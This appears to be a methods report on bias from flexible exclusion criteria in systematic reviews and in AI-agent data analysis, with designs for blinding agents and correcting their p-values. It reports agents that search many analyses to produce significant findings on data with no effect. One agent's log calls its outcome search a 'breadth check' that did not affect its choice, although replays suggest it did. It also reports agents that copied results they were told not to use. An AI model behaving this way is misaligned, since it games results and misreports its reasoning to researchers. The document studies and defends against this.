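Kirkham and colleagues tested whether review authors add outcomes, or promote them to primary, because the results were good. If so, added or promoted outcomes should be significant more often than unchanged ones. Of 26 added or promoted outcomes, 14 (54%) had a significant pooled result, compared with 67 of 206 (33%) unchanged outcomes, a ratio of 1.66 (95% interval 1.10 to 2.49). Demoted outcomes were significant about as often as unchanged ones, but there were only 13 of them.

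That pattern has an innocent explanation as well. Authors may promote an outcome because many trials measured it, and pooling more trials makes a real effect easier to detect. So Kirkham and colleagues also asked the authors of the 48 reviews with a changed primary outcome why they had changed it. Of the 28 who gave a reason:

- 8 made the change after reading the trials' results
- 7 made it before reading them
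- 7 followed advice from editors or peer reviewers
- 4 reviews had new authors with a different view of what mattered
- 2 found no published results for the planned outcome

Eight reviews were changed after their authors had read the results, and none of the eight disclosed the change. Twenty authors did not reply or could not remember, so the true share might be higher or lower than 8 in 28.

Tricco and colleagues (2016) found no significant link between changed outcomes and favorable results in reviews registered in PROSPERO, but Siebert and colleagues say the groups in that study may have been too small to detect one. The evidence that changes favor significant results is therefore suggestive, and it covers only changes to outcomes. Changing which populations or study designs are eligible could have the same effect, but Kirkham and colleagues did not test this.

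An agent has fewer good reasons to depart from a protocol. The reviews that Siebert and colleagues examined appeared an average of 31 months after their protocols, long enough for authors to leave and new trials to come out. AutoSynthesis finished in half an hour, so any change between its plan and its result would more likely be a response to what it had read.

### Refining criteria during the search

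Guidance for reviews in software engineering is looser. According to Huotala and colleagues, reviewers draft their criteria with the protocol but may refine them during the search. This makes sense in a field where authors use the same word for different things and study designs vary.

Health reviewers sometimes need to do the same. Suppose the protocol for the reading course accepts only lessons given in a classroom, but the search shows that most recent trials taught the course online. Keeping the rule would give a precise answer about a version of the course that few schools still use. *The PRISMA Statement for Reporting Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses* lists broadening criteria that proved too narrow as a legitimate change. *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration* acknowledges that review authors cannot foresee everything and recommends that they report the details of any amendment.

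The danger is that reviewers discover the need for a change while reading abstracts, which usually state the results. A reviewer who has just read that online courses failed may be slower to notice that the classroom rule is too narrow. Refinement is much safer under a procedure like this:

1. Test the draft criteria on a random sample of papers with the results removed. Rewrite any criterion that two screeners interpret differently, and test the new wording too.
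2. Fix the criteria before screening the remaining papers.
3. If a later change is necessary, record the date, the reason and which results the person who proposed it had seen.
4. Apply the new rule to every paper, including those already accepted or rejected.
5. Report the pooled result under both the old and the new criteria.

The fourth step prevents the problem in the job programme, where the agent looked for duplicates only among people who had lost money. The time needed to rescreen thousands of papers might stop a human team from taking this step, but an agent can do it overnight.

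A recent example shows how much the third step should cover. *Airway management and anaesthetic interventions for children with cleft lip and/or palate* registered its protocol in March 2026, then clarified that only randomized trials would count. The review disclosed the amendment and said it was made before any results were pooled, without regard to the size, direction or significance of the pooled effects. That is better than most reviews manage, but it leaves open whether the reviewers knew the results of individual trials. If they had seen results of 0.30, 0.20, 0.00 and −0.20, for example, they could have told which study brings down the average without pooling them.

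Readers must also be able to find the amendments. *Outcomes in Cochrane Systematic Reviews Addressing Four Common Eye Conditions* looked for the protocols of 57 reviews and found a published update for only one. It recommends that Cochrane amend its protocols formally, as researchers do for clinical trials, so that each change leaves a public record.

### Criteria written by someone who knows the results

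Kirkham and colleagues write that a review's methods should be decided without prior knowledge of results. Few reviews can meet this standard, because people who know a field well enough to write good criteria have usually read its main studies. Knowing those studies' results can shape the criteria they write, as with the fixed list of countries.

Suppose the reading course does nothing, and four equally precise studies differ only by chance. If the author knows the results and always finds a reasonable criterion that excludes the least favorable study, about 7% of such reviews will report a significant benefit, compared with 2.5% if all four studies are included. Comparing the review with its protocol would not reveal the selective exclusion, because the two would match.

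An agent may know the results too, because its model's training data probably includes the abstracts of many published studies. None of the studies of reviewing agents discussed earlier tested whether this knowledge affects the criteria agents write.

One remedy is to have someone else write the criteria. A statistician who has never read the reading trials could work from the question and a list of ways in which such studies differ, such as the children's ages or the length of the course. An expert would probably have to supply the list, and could influence the criteria by choosing what to include in it. A second session of the same model would not help, because it has the same training. An older model, trained before the main studies appeared, would not know their results, but it might write worse criteria.

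Another remedy is to screen papers with the results masked. Some medical researchers have proposed hiding the authors, institutions and journals from screeners, but experiments suggest that this does not improve reviews. Hiding the results deals more directly with outcome-dependent exclusion. It has been too laborious for most teams, since someone has to edit every paper, but a language model could do most of the work:

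1. One session removes the findings and conclusions from each paper, leaving the participants, the design and the outcomes measured.
2. A second session, or a person, applies the criteria to what remains.
3. The reviewers save the list of included studies where neither session can change it.
4. Only then does anyone extract the results.

The model in the second session might still recognize a famous trial from its methods. A reviewer could check by giving the model the masked papers, with no web access, and asking whether each study found a benefit. Some correct answers would be guesses, because most published studies report a benefit, so the reviewer should compare the model's accuracy on older studies with its accuracy on similar ones published after its training ended. If it does much better on the older ones, it has probably memorized their results.

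Masking stops a screener from bending a criterion to fit a result, but it doesn't help if someone wrote the criterion with the results in mind. In the reading example, a masked screener would apply the 80% rule correctly and still exclude the study the author wanted excluded.

The strongest remedy is to fix the criteria and then count only studies whose results come out later. Medical researchers call this a prospective meta-analysis, and it resembles the proposal to preregister for the next language model. It works even if the author knows the older studies well, provided nobody has seen the new results in a preprint or conference talk. An agent with web access would also have to finish its criteria before the new results came out.

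Relying only on new studies delays the review and makes its estimate less precise. If the course raised scores by 0.10 standard deviations, three new studies as precise as the old ones would give a significant result only about 41% of the time, compared with about 75% for all seven. A team that cannot wait could pool all seven and report the new studies separately. If the benefit appears only in the older studies, the criteria may have been chosen to produce it.

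### Who is responsible for an AI system's decisions

The main guidance on using AI in reviews is RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis). Its lead author, Thomas, explains in a set of slides that people kept asking him and his colleagues which tools to use, but they had too little evidence to answer. They intend to keep updating the guidance as evidence comes in.

*Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel‐Storr and colleagues, 2025) sets out a common position adopted by four organizations that publish reviews: Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration (social policy), JBI (health care) and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. Under this position, review authors remain responsible for their methods and findings, including the decision to use AI and its effect on the result. They are therefore responsible for the error if a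 model wrongly excludes a study.

Authors must declare any use of AI that makes or suggests a judgment, and study eligibility is the first example given. Help with spelling or grammar generally does not count. For each tool, they should report:

- its name, version and the dates of use
- what they used it for, and any changes they made to it
- why they think it is accurate enough for this review, with evidence
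- any financial or other interest they have in it, and who funded it
- its limitations and possible biases, and how these might affect the review

They should also publish the prompts, outputs and code where practical. The protocol should state the decision to use AI, and the statement includes a template paragraph for describing it. For the reading course, the completed paragraph might name the model that will apply the population rule, cite a test of that model on education studies, and disclose that the model will be given only abstracts.

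Flemyng and colleagues require human oversight but let authors decide how much each review needs. They suggest using AI as a second screener in rapid reviews, where one person often screens alone and misses an estimated 13% of relevant studies. If the AI missed half of the relevant studies, independently of which ones the person missed, and the review kept every paper that either accepted, the two together would miss about 6.5%.

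Two models would be a poor substitute for this pair. They would miss 25% of the relevant studies if their errors were unrelated and 50% if their errors were identical. Huotala and colleagues expect models to share many errors because much of their training data overlaps. When two models disagree, there is also no majority, so someone has to decide which papers a person will check.

The position does not specifically require authors to report whether a model had already learned the results of the studies it judged. Developers are supposed to describe their training data publicly. That would help, but a reviewer can't determine from a general description whether the model had learned the results of four trials of a reading course. Authors could add the end date of the model's training and the results of a memory test like the one above to the protocol. They could also state which study results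 they already knew themselves.

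## Writing criteria for an agent: clinical-trial rules applied to a survey dataset

Drug trials have stricter exclusion rules than literature reviews, partly because a company could make a useless drug look effective by selectively dropping patients. The main guideline, E9, comes from the ICH, a body in which drug regulators and manufacturers from the European Union, Japan and the United States agree on common standards. The US regulator, the FDA, published it as *International Conference on Harmonisation; Guidance on Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials; Availability* (1998). Under E9, a company writes a protocol before the trial begins, covering the design and the main features of the analysis. According to the guideline, bias can arise when someone who knows the patients' outcomes decides whom to exclude.

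### Keeping everyone in the trial

E9's central principle is intention to treat, which means analyzing all patients in the groups they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they took the drug. Suppose a drug does nothing, and 50 of 100 patients recover in both the drug group and the control group. The drug causes nausea, so the 20 sickest patients stop taking it, and only 2 of them recover. An analyst who leaves out those 20 finds that 48 of the other 80 recovered, or 60%, compared with 50% in the control group.

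Permutt (2025), giving his own views in slides for a talk, states the principle that comparisons of all randomized patients are valid but comparisons of subsets may be confounded. E9 also describes a per-protocol set, which Permutt considers "not useful". It contains only patients who followed the protocol closely enough, much like the finishers in the job programme.

In practice, statisticians use a full analysis set, which is as close as possible to everyone randomized. E9 accepts a few reasons for leaving someone out, namely that the patient failed a major entry criterion, never took a dose, or provided no data after randomization. Excluding patients who failed an entry criterion is safe only under four conditions, which also make sense for the immigration survey:

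| Condition | In a trial limited to adults | In the immigration survey |
|---|---|---|
| Staff measured the criterion before randomization | Date of birth on the entry form | Country and survey year, which do not depend on anyone's view of welfare |
| The judgment is objective | Under 18 on the day of entry | A code in the file, not "poor-quality interview" |
| Everyone gets equal scrutiny | Check every birth date, not just those of patients who got worse | Check every country, not just the one with a surprising result |
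| The exclusion covers every violation | Exclude all patients under 18 | Exclude all matching records |

The survey has no randomization, so meeting these conditions does not make the comparison fair. Countries with many immigrants differ from other countries in many ways, and no exclusion rule can correct for that. The conditions only make it harder for an analyst to add bias by choosing convenient exclusions.

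### Review before anyone knows the groups

In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor the staff know who received the drug. E9 provides for a blind review after the last measurement but before anyone reveals the groups, in which statisticians check the data and settle the remaining details of the analysis. If they discover that one clinic recorded weight in pounds instead of kilograms, they can decide what to do without knowing which group the decision will help. The company records when the statisticians finalized the plan and when the groups were revealed.

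Entry criteria can also change during a trial, for example because of new medical knowledge or because strict criteria slow recruitment too much. E9 allows this if the company keeps the treatment groups hidden and documents the change in an amendment. If the data contain outliers that the protocol did not cover, statisticians should run one analysis with the actual values and at least one that removes or reduces the outliers' effect, then discuss any differences between the results.

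With the immigration survey, hiding the welfare answers from an agent is safer than hiding the immigration figures. Hiding only the immigration figures would imitate blind review, which hides the groups but shows the outcomes. It would not work well, because a language model can already tell roughly which countries have many immigrants. Replacing country names with random labels would help, but the number of respondents or an unusual set of education codes could still identify a country.

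### Whose support is the question about?

ICH (2020) added a framework to E9, in an addendum known as E9(R1), for stating exactly what a trial should estimate. The ICH calls this target an estimand. It specifies the treatments, the population, the outcome variable and the summary used to compare groups, such as a difference in means. It also specifies how to handle intercurrent events, which happen after treatment starts and affect either the outcome or its meaning. In a trial of a painkiller, one such event is that a patient takes a second painkiller. The addendum describes five ways to handle this:

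| Strategy | What the analyst does about the second painkiller |
|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Uses the patient's pain score anyway |
| Composite | Counts taking it as a treatment failure |
| Hypothetical | Estimates the pain score the patient would have had without it |
| While on treatment | Uses only the scores from before the patient took it |
| Principal stratum | Studies only the kind of patient who would not need it in either group |

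Intention to treat corresponds to the treatment-policy strategy. Before the addendum, statisticians often handled intercurrent events by choosing an analysis set, which could change the question without anyone saying so. ICH now recommends that the analysis follow from the estimand.

The immigration question needs the same care, because immigration changes who answers the survey. Suppose 60% of native-born residents and 80% of immigrants support public housing. If the immigrant share rises from 5% to 15%, overall support rises from 61% to 63%, although nobody has changed their mind. Overall support would still rise even if native-born support fell by one point. An agent that had to find an effect could switch between "all residents" and "native-born residents", since either is a reasonable reading of "the public".

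The addendum also helps distinguish a robustness check from a new question. A sensitivity analysis tests whether the conclusion holds under different assumptions about the same estimand. Adding Eastern European countries to a study of long-established welfare states changes the population, so the new estimate answers a different question. A report should label it that way, even if the two estimates agree.

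### Four choices that nobody wrote down

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* shows what happens when a survey analysis lacks this kind of detail. Claude Code and Codex tried to reproduce 72 coefficients from Brady and Finnigan's immigration study. When they had the original code, they matched essentially all of them. Without it, Claude Code exactly matched every published figure for a coefficient less than 1% of the time, on average. The agents matched the direction and significance of the effect between 69% and 98% of the time, depending on the agent and how much information it had.

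*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* traces the remaining errors it inspected mainly to four choices that appear in the code but in neither the article nor its supplement:

- In the 1996 income data, 999,996 means that the person gave no answer.
- Someone has to decide whether people outside the labour force count as self-employed, not self-employed or missing.
- The 1996 and 2006 surveys use different education codes, which the analyst has to sort into the same three levels.
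- The model needs one country as a baseline, which the analyst leaves out of its list of country indicators.

Runs handled these choices differently, and the sample size varied by up to about 1,000 respondents per outcome. The choice of baseline country probably didn't contribute to the difference, because changing the baseline in an ordinary regression does not remove any rows. It is also unclear how much the agents had to guess about education and self-employment, because the instructions included some of the codes for both.

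The income code could badly distort an analysis. If 900 people in a sample of 1,000 have a mean income of 30,000 and the other 100 have the code 999,996, an agent that reads the code as money gets a mean of about 127,000. An outlier rule with a cut-off of three standard deviations would not exclude the 100 false incomes, because they lie just inside the limit. An agent that treats the code as missing gets the right mean, but the software may then drop all 100 people from any model that includes income.

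Controlling for self-employment could remove pensioners, students and homemakers from the analysis if that column is blank for them, and their views on welfare may well differ from those of people with jobs.

In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) found similar gaps in other research. They gave agents the data and a description of the methods from 48 economics and political science papers, but withheld the code and results. The three agents that most often matched the direction of an effect did so 85% to 91% of the time. Kohler and colleagues attribute most of the errors to papers that did not fully describe their methods, and fewer to the agents. One paper did not explain how its data coded political parties, and Claude Code assumed that 100 meant Democrats when the correct code was 200.

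That ranking of causes is less certain than it looks, because a language model identified the causes. For one table, several agents replaced the same specialized method with a simpler one. The model classified this as Claude Code's fault, but as the paper's fault when other agents did much the same. Still, the examples show that missing details were a common problem. Kohler and colleagues also found that about half of the coefficients differed significantly between two runs by the same agent on the same paper, though the overall grade for a table was usually stable.

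### The criteria written out

The criteria below are for one version of the immigration question, whether support for public housing falls as the immigrant share of the population rises. The estimand covers all adult residents, including immigrants. A country-wave is one country in one survey wave.

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Unit | Each row is one interview. The immigrant share is the same for everyone in a country-wave and comes from the year before the survey. |
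| Waves | Use 1996, 2006 and 2016 (files ZA2900, ZA4700 and ZA6900). |
| Countries | Include a country if it belonged to the OECD on 1 January 1986 and took part in at least two of these waves. Drop any country-wave that Freedom House did not rate "Free" that year. |
| Borders | Follow the borders in the immigration data. Combine East and West Germany, using the survey's weights. |
| Missing codes | Set every code for "no answer", "refused" or "don't know" to missing, using the codebook for that wave. This includes 999,996 for income in 1996. Treat a dot in the country data as missing. |
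| Work | Count people outside the labour force as not self-employed. |
| Income and education | Divide income into fifths within each country-wave, and education into three levels using an attached list of codes. Give each variable an extra group for "not stated", so that nobody drops out for lack of an answer. |
| Duplicates | If two rows in a country-wave have the same respondent number and identical contents, keep one. If their contents differ, drop both. |
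| Age | Drop people under 18 and people with no recorded age. |
| Outliers | Do not drop any person or country for having an extreme value. |
| Housing answer | Drop people who did not choose one of the four answers on the scale. |
| Minimum size | Drop a country-wave with fewer than 500 people left. |
| Order | Apply the missing codes first, then waves, borders, countries, duplicates, age, housing answer and minimum size. Then check again that each country has at least two waves. |
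| Baseline | Use the first country in alphabetical order. |

The attached list would also name the column for each question in each file. The housing question, for example, is v44 in 1996 and V33 in 2006. Country codes need a list as well, because the 1996 file uses its own numbers and the 2006 file uses an international standard.

Some of these rules have a better basis than others. The OECD admitted no new members between New Zealand in 1973 and Mexico in 1994, so any cut-off date in between gives the same list, which makes it hard to influence the result by adjusting the date. But moving the date to the end of 1996 could add Mexico, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and South Korea, if they met the other conditions. The three waves are evenly spaced and all come after German reunification, which is a reason to choose them regardless of their results.

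The minimum of 500 is more arbitrary. In a simple random sample of that size, the standard error of a percentage is at most about 2.2 points. Lowering the minimum to 400 would raise this to 2.5 points, which hardly matters, and might allow another country to be included. Using "not stated" groups for missing income and education keeps people in the sample, but it adjusts for those variables less well than a good method for estimating the missing values would.

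### When the rules run into trouble

Even precise criteria can leave an agent with a sample that makes no sense, so the plan should cover these cases too:

| Problem | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| A country has only one wave left | Drops the country and records why |
| A country-wave is empty, or has no immigration figure | Records it as empty and does not fill it in from another year |
| A rule about individual people removes everyone, or more than a fifth of a country-wave | Stops until a person has checked the code |
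| Fewer than ten countries remain | Reports that the data cannot test the hypothesis |
| The file contains a value that the codebook does not list | Sets the value to missing, keeps the person and records the case |
| No rule covers a row | Keeps it and records the case |

The order of the checks matters when the minimum-size rule leaves a country with only one wave. Suppose a country has 1,100 respondents in 1996 and 420 in 2006, and did not take part in 2016. It passes the two-wave check, then loses 2006 because 420 is below the minimum. If the agent doesn't repeat the two-wave check, the 1996 respondents stay in the sample. In a model that compares each country with itself over time, they would provide almost no information about immigration but would add 1,100 people to the reported sample size.

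When a rule removes everyone, the cause is usually a coding mistake. For example, an agent that selects countries in the 1996 file using the 2006 codes could end up with nobody, or with the wrong countries. The person who checks the code can correct it to match the rule but cannot change the rule without an amendment. Some sensible rules will also trigger the check, since more than a fifth of people in a country might decline to answer the housing question. In that case, the person can let the agent continue.

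If fewer than ten countries remain, the agent needs to be able to conclude that the hypothesis is not testable, one of three conclusions the immigration experiment allowed. Without that option, an agent has a reason to loosen a criterion until it has enough data to report a result.

The rule for cases that no other rule covers is the most important one in the table. Kohler and colleagues told their agents to make reasonable assumptions where the description was incomplete and to note them in the code. That was appropriate for a reproduction, where the researchers could compare the result with a published one. In a new analysis, the same instruction would restore much of the freedom that the criteria were meant to remove. Keeping the row by default is not always right, but the agent cannot use that default to drop inconvenient respondents. If the software cannot run without a decision, the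 agent should stop and ask someone who has not seen the housing answers.

### Building the sample without the answers

Telling an agent to ignore the results is weak protection. Kohler and colleagues found that agents in early versions of their system often copied a paper's results when they had access to them. In the final version, the researchers blanked out the numbers in every table and told the agents to stay inside their own folder. The papers were still on the same machine, so the researchers searched the logs for mentions of forbidden files and repeated any run in which results had leaked.

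A stronger arrangement for the housing question would keep the answers out of reach:

1. A fixed script gives every respondent a random key and moves the housing answers to a machine that the agent cannot access. It also moves the other welfare questions and any questions about government spending, because people's answers to those would give a good idea of their views on housing.
2. The script gives the agent one extra column, which shows whether each person gave a usable housing answer but not what it was.
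3. The agent writes code to build the sample and records how many people each rule removes from each country-wave.
4. It tests the rest of its code on scrambled answers.
5. The researcher freezes the code and the list of keys, with a hash stored where the agent cannot change it.
6. The script attaches the real answers to those keys and runs the frozen code.
7. If anyone changes a criterion after that, the report gives the date, the reason and both results.

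The counts from the third step might look like this for one country-wave (the numbers are made up):

| Step | People removed | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews in the file | – | 1,240 |
| Duplicates | 3 | 1,237 |
| Under 18 or no recorded age | 35 | 1,202 |
| No usable housing answer | 62 | 1,140 |

If a second agent ended up with 1,010 people, a reader could compare the two logs to find where the agents diverged. The second agent might have dropped 130 people who did not state their income. A reader who saw only the final sample sizes would know that the agents disagreed, but not why.

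In the fourth step, the script has to shuffle answers across the entire file. Shuffling them only among people in the same country-wave, the more obvious method, would leave each country-wave's average unchanged. Since immigration figures also apply to whole country-waves, the agent would see nearly the real result. Shuffling across the file lets the agent check that its code runs, while any link it finds between immigration and housing is due to chance.

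### Hidden numbers in physics

Physicists have long used a similar method called blind analysis. They temporarily remove labels or alter the data, complete their checks and corrections, and only then look at the true result. In *Blind analysis* (2015), the psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter recommend that other fields adopt the practice from particle physics and cosmology. They recount that new measurements of physical constants used to agree with published values more closely than their margins of error would predict. Researchers seem to have looked harder for mistakes when a result was unexpected.

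One common technique is to add a secret number to the result. Physicists can still see whether the data look sensible, but they don't know whether the answer matches the published value, so they can't stop checking because it matches.

Adding a secret number to the slope would not stop an agent from choosing exclusions that favor a particular sign. In the earlier example with five countries, the slope was −0.6 without the fifth country and +0.18 with it. If the script adds 1.1 to both, the agent sees 0.5 and 1.28. It does not know the true slope, but it can still tell that dropping the fifth country lowers it, so it can drop that country to favor a negative result.

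The script could also decide at random whether to reverse the direction of the changes in support before adding the secret number. If it did, the agent would see 1.7 without the fifth country and 0.92 with it, so dropping the country would appear to raise the slope. Since the agent does not know whether the script reversed the data, it cannot tell which exclusion helps. This approach is useful when someone has to examine patterns in the outcome. For applying the written criteria, withholding the answers is simpler and harder to get around.

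### Faults that only the answers reveal

Hiding the answers from the agent also hides faults that are visible only in them. If someone entered the housing scale backwards in one country, 85% support would appear as 15%, and the agent could select the sample exactly as the written rules require without noticing.

A separate checker can look for this kind of fault using the answers to all six welfare questions, without seeing the immigration figures or country names. People who want the government to provide housing usually also want it to support the unemployed and the old. If the housing answers in one country-wave are negatively correlated with the answers to most of the other questions, the checker flags it. A person then checks the survey's documentation and reverses the scale only if it confirms the mistake. The checker must test every country-wave in the same way, as the third E9 condition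 requires.

This check would miss some problems. A poor translation might make a question sound more generous in one language and raise support by ten points, which would look to the checker like a real difference between countries. Someone might recognize the problem only when one country stands out in the final result. It would then be too late to decide blind whether to exclude that country, and the best option is to report the result with and without it, as E9 recommends for unforeseen outliers.

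### When a fixed rule is wrong

Fixing the criteria also means that a bad rule stays in force. Suppose the fifth country in the slope example had 480 usable answers in one of its waves. The minimum of 500 would exclude it, and the slope in the main result would be negative instead of positive. Whoever chose 500 wanted to avoid imprecise estimates and probably would not have cared about 20 missing answers.

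Lowering the minimum to 450 would be sensible if it were decided before seeing the effect on the slope. Once that effect is known, the original result should remain the main one, with the amended result beside it. A reader who sees both will rightly conclude that the data do not settle the question. Reporting only the version that was significant would raise the false-positive rate, just as trying several outlier rules does.

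Factual mistakes are different because they can be confirmed whatever the results are. If the plan had listed the wrong code for missing income, for example, the codebook would show the error. The report could then put the corrected result first, as long as it still gave the original.

The minimum of 500 is a judgment, so the codebook cannot show that it is wrong. The researcher could set the minimum at 450 for the next survey wave before anyone has seen the answers, then test the hypothesis again with the new data.

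## Correcting for the agent's choice afterwards: replay and the m-value

Fixing every criterion in advance stops an agent from using anything it learns from the data. Gunsilius and colleagues agree that a complete plan would solve the selection problem, but argue that it would remove the flexibility that makes agents useful and that people rarely use agents with one. The agent could instead explore one half of the data and test its finding on the other, but they consider that too restrictive as well. They propose letting the agent choose freely, measuring how strongly the results influenced its choice, and raising the p-value accordingly.

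### How selection changes a p-value

The main example is an agent that considers teenagers and adults, then reports the effect of the minimum wage on teenagers. If it would have reported on teenagers whatever the data showed, the p-value needs no correction. If it reports on them mainly when the effect looks large, small p-values will be too common among its reports.

Suppose the minimum wage has no effect on teenagers, and the agent analyzes 100,000 datasets that differ only by chance. The p-value for teenagers will be 0.03 or less in 3% of them. The agent's choices might look like this (the numbers are made up):

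| p-value for teenagers | Datasets | Agent reports on teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 or less | 3,000 | 1,815 (60.5%) |
| Above 0.03 | 97,000 | 23,185 (23.9%) |
| All | 100,000 | 25,000 (25%) |

Of the 25,000 reports on teenagers, 1,815 (7.26%) have a p-value of 0.03 or less, so a reader who sees one of these reports with p = 0.03 should treat that p-value as about 0.07.

Bayes' rule gives the same result in general. If *u* is the reported p-value and there is no true effect, then

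Pr(*p* ≤ *u* | chosen) = Pr(*p* ≤ *u*) × Pr(chosen | *p* ≤ *u*) / Pr(chosen).

The first factor on the right is *u*, because a valid p-value falls at or below *u* with probability *u*. Gunsilius and colleagues call the rest the selection multiplier, λ. It is the probability that the agent chooses the analysis when the result is at least this favorable, divided by the probability that it chooses the analysis overall. In the example, λ is 0.605/0.25 = 2.42, and *u*λ is 0.03 × 2.42 = 0.0726.

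To calculate this, a researcher needs only two probabilities. Let *a*₁ be the chance that the agent chooses the analysis when its p-value is at most *u*, and *a*₀ the chance when it is higher. Then

corrected *p* = *u* *a*₁ / (*u* *a*₁ + (1 − *u*) *a*₀).

The multiplier depends on *u*, so a researcher can't estimate it at one p-value and apply it to another. With the same *a*₁ and *a*₀, a reported p-value of 0.20 becomes 0.39, whereas multiplying by 2.42 would give 0.48.

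### Replaying the agent

Nobody can ask a human analyst to forget a dataset and start again, but a researcher can reset an agent. The procedure works like this:

1. Run the agent once on the full data and keep its code and p-value.
2. Draw many smaller random samples from the data and run the saved code on each. Sort them by whether the p-value is at or below the original one.
3. Give some samples of each kind to fresh agents with the original prompt.
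4. Ask each agent to state its model and the hypothesis it tested, including the population and outcome. Then show it the original agent's statement and ask whether the two match.
5. Use the share of matches in each group as *a*₁ and *a*₀.

No person appears more than once in the same sample. The bootstrap, a common alternative, draws with replacement, so some rows repeat, and an agent might notice them and remove them as duplicates. Gunsilius and colleagues also had to change the sample sizes in the codebook, because early agents spent time trying to explain why the sizes didn't match the data.

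### False positives on data with no effect

The main test simulated 2,000 participants, half of them randomly assigned to an employment programme that had no effect. The agent's task was to produce a "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the next study, and it could choose the outcome, the sample restrictions and the details of the regression.

| Agent's model | Datasets with a significant finding |
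|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% |

The data had nine outcomes, each measured twice. Testing each of the 18 measurements once on the full sample would give at least one significant result in at most 60% of datasets, so three of the models must also have tried other analyses, such as subgroups or different controls. The individual tests were sound. When the researchers ran GPT-6-Luna's chosen analyses on new data with no effect, 4.1% to 5.9% of the results were significant, about what chance would produce.

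These rates apply to agents asked to find something interesting. An agent with a single, well-defined question would have less room to search.

When the researchers applied the correction to GPT-6-Luna's findings on simulated data, with 640 replays per finding, the share of false positives fell from 98% to 5.1%. On data from three published experiments, with a shuffled or invented treatment, it fell from 97.1% to 5.9%. Each corrected rate comes from about 100 datasets, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 12%. In 19 of the 99 simulated datasets, no replay chose the original analysis again. In such cases, the method gives no estimate and treats the finding as not significant.

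The median multiplier in the simulated data was 19, so a typical finding needed a reported p-value below about 0.0026 to stay significant. A correction that large also hides real effects. In a second set of simulations, the programme raised employment after 12 months:

| Share of datasets with a significant result | No effect | 6.2 points | 9.6 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of employment fixed in advance | 5% (expected) | 78.8% | 99.0% |
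| Agent's own p-value | 98.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Corrected p-value, 240 replays | 2.0% | 49.5% | 87.9% |

When the effect was smaller, fixing the test in advance detected it far more often than correcting for the agent's choice afterwards. But this comparison assumes that the researcher knew to test employment. Only four of the 18 outcomes responded to the programme, and a researcher who had planned to test self-rated health would have found an effect only by chance.

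### Immigration and the minimum wage again

Gunsilius and colleagues also gave GPT-6-Luna the immigration surveys, along with a request from an imaginary researcher at a pro-immigration think tank who wanted to lead with the most compelling finding. The agent tested all six welfare questions and chose the one about supporting the unemployed because it had "the clearest negative estimate". An immigrant share that was 10 percentage points higher was associated with 4.6 points less support on a 100-point scale (p = 0.0123).

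The replays used random sets of 16 of the 46 countries. The agent chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 favorable samples and 32 of 500 others, so *a*₁ is 0.158, *a*₀ is 0.064 and λ is 2.42. The corrected p-value is 0.0299, which is still significant. The agent had written in its log that looking at the other questions was a "breadth check" and did not affect its choice, but the replays suggest that it did.

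The minimum-wage data came from Card and Krueger's 1994 study of 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania. New Jersey had raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05. The agent was asked for the most statistically compelling finding it could justify, and it reported that the increase added 2.97 employees per restaurant (p = 0.0252). Card and Krueger's estimate was 2.30 (p = 0.055). They counted managers, used different standard errors and kept only the 357 restaurants with employment and wage data from both survey rounds.

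In 3,000 replays, the agent chose its analysis in 12.6% of favorable samples and 7.2% of the others. This gives a multiplier of 1.72 and a corrected p-value of 0.0433. The upper bound, which allows for the limited number of replays, is 0.052, so the result narrowly fails the test. With two stronger GPT models, the corrected p-values were 0.051 and 0.053.

For Claude Sonnet 5.5, λ was almost exactly 1. The model declined to lead with the smallest p-value "from about 30 looks". It mentioned Card and Krueger's paper in 18.7% of its logs, but hiding the origin of the data barely changed λ, which was then 1.01. On the simulated employment programme, however, the same model reported a false finding 74% of the time, so a researcher can't assume that an agent measured on one task will behave the same way on another.

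### Why an agent's own correction fails

Agents sometimes try to correct for having run many tests. The simplest method, Bonferroni's, multiplies the p-value by the number of tests, and Holm's method does the same to the smallest p-value. GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 tests on the minimum-wage data and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. The replay correction raised the original p-value to only 0.053.

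Both methods work only if someone lists, before seeing the data, every analysis the agent might have reported had the data been different. An agent's count covers only the analyses it ran, which is the problem Gelman and Loken described. In replays on smaller samples, GPT-6.1-Sol counted from 6 to 194 tests, and between 25% and 36% of its replays chose an analysis that was not among the original 26. The replays produced 129 different analyses, and multiplying the p-value of 0.027 by just 38 already gives more than 1. The agent's list was therefore too short for a valid correction, although correcting for even that many tests would make the finding non-significant.

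Agents also apply these corrections inconsistently. On the simulated data with no effect, GPT-6.1-Sol and both Claude models corrected nearly all their significant findings somewhere in the report, while GPT-6-Luna corrected 58%. But no agent returned the corrected p-value as its main result, and only 7% to 25% of reports on significant findings gave it in the opening.

### What the replay correction assumes

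| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Nobody revised the prompt after seeing the data | A user notices a bad Tuesday and tells the agent to leave it out |
| Results influence the agent's choice about as much in small samples as in the full data | The agent drops clinics with fewer than 50 patients, and few clinics are that large in a small sample |
| The agent describes its analysis accurately | It reports on "all participants", but its code dropped some |
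| The agent chooses the same analysis reasonably often | The prompt is so open that every run reports something different |
| The units sampled are independent | Neighboring countries share a recession |

The first assumption excludes many of the ways people use agents. If a user writes "leave out Tuesday" after seeing the results, every replay will leave out Tuesday, λ will be 1 and the p-value will not change. The correction accounts only for the agent's choices, so it would miss many of the requests that Meta's staff made.

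The second assumption is hard to check. In theory, the samples should be a very small share of the data. They were 10% in the simulations but 35% of the countries and 37% of the restaurants in the two applications. When the researchers reran the agent on the full immigration data, it chose the original analysis in 13 of 20 runs (65%), compared with 16% of the favorable samples. The method requires only λ to be stable, but the difference between these rates shows how much the size of the dataset can change an agent's choices.

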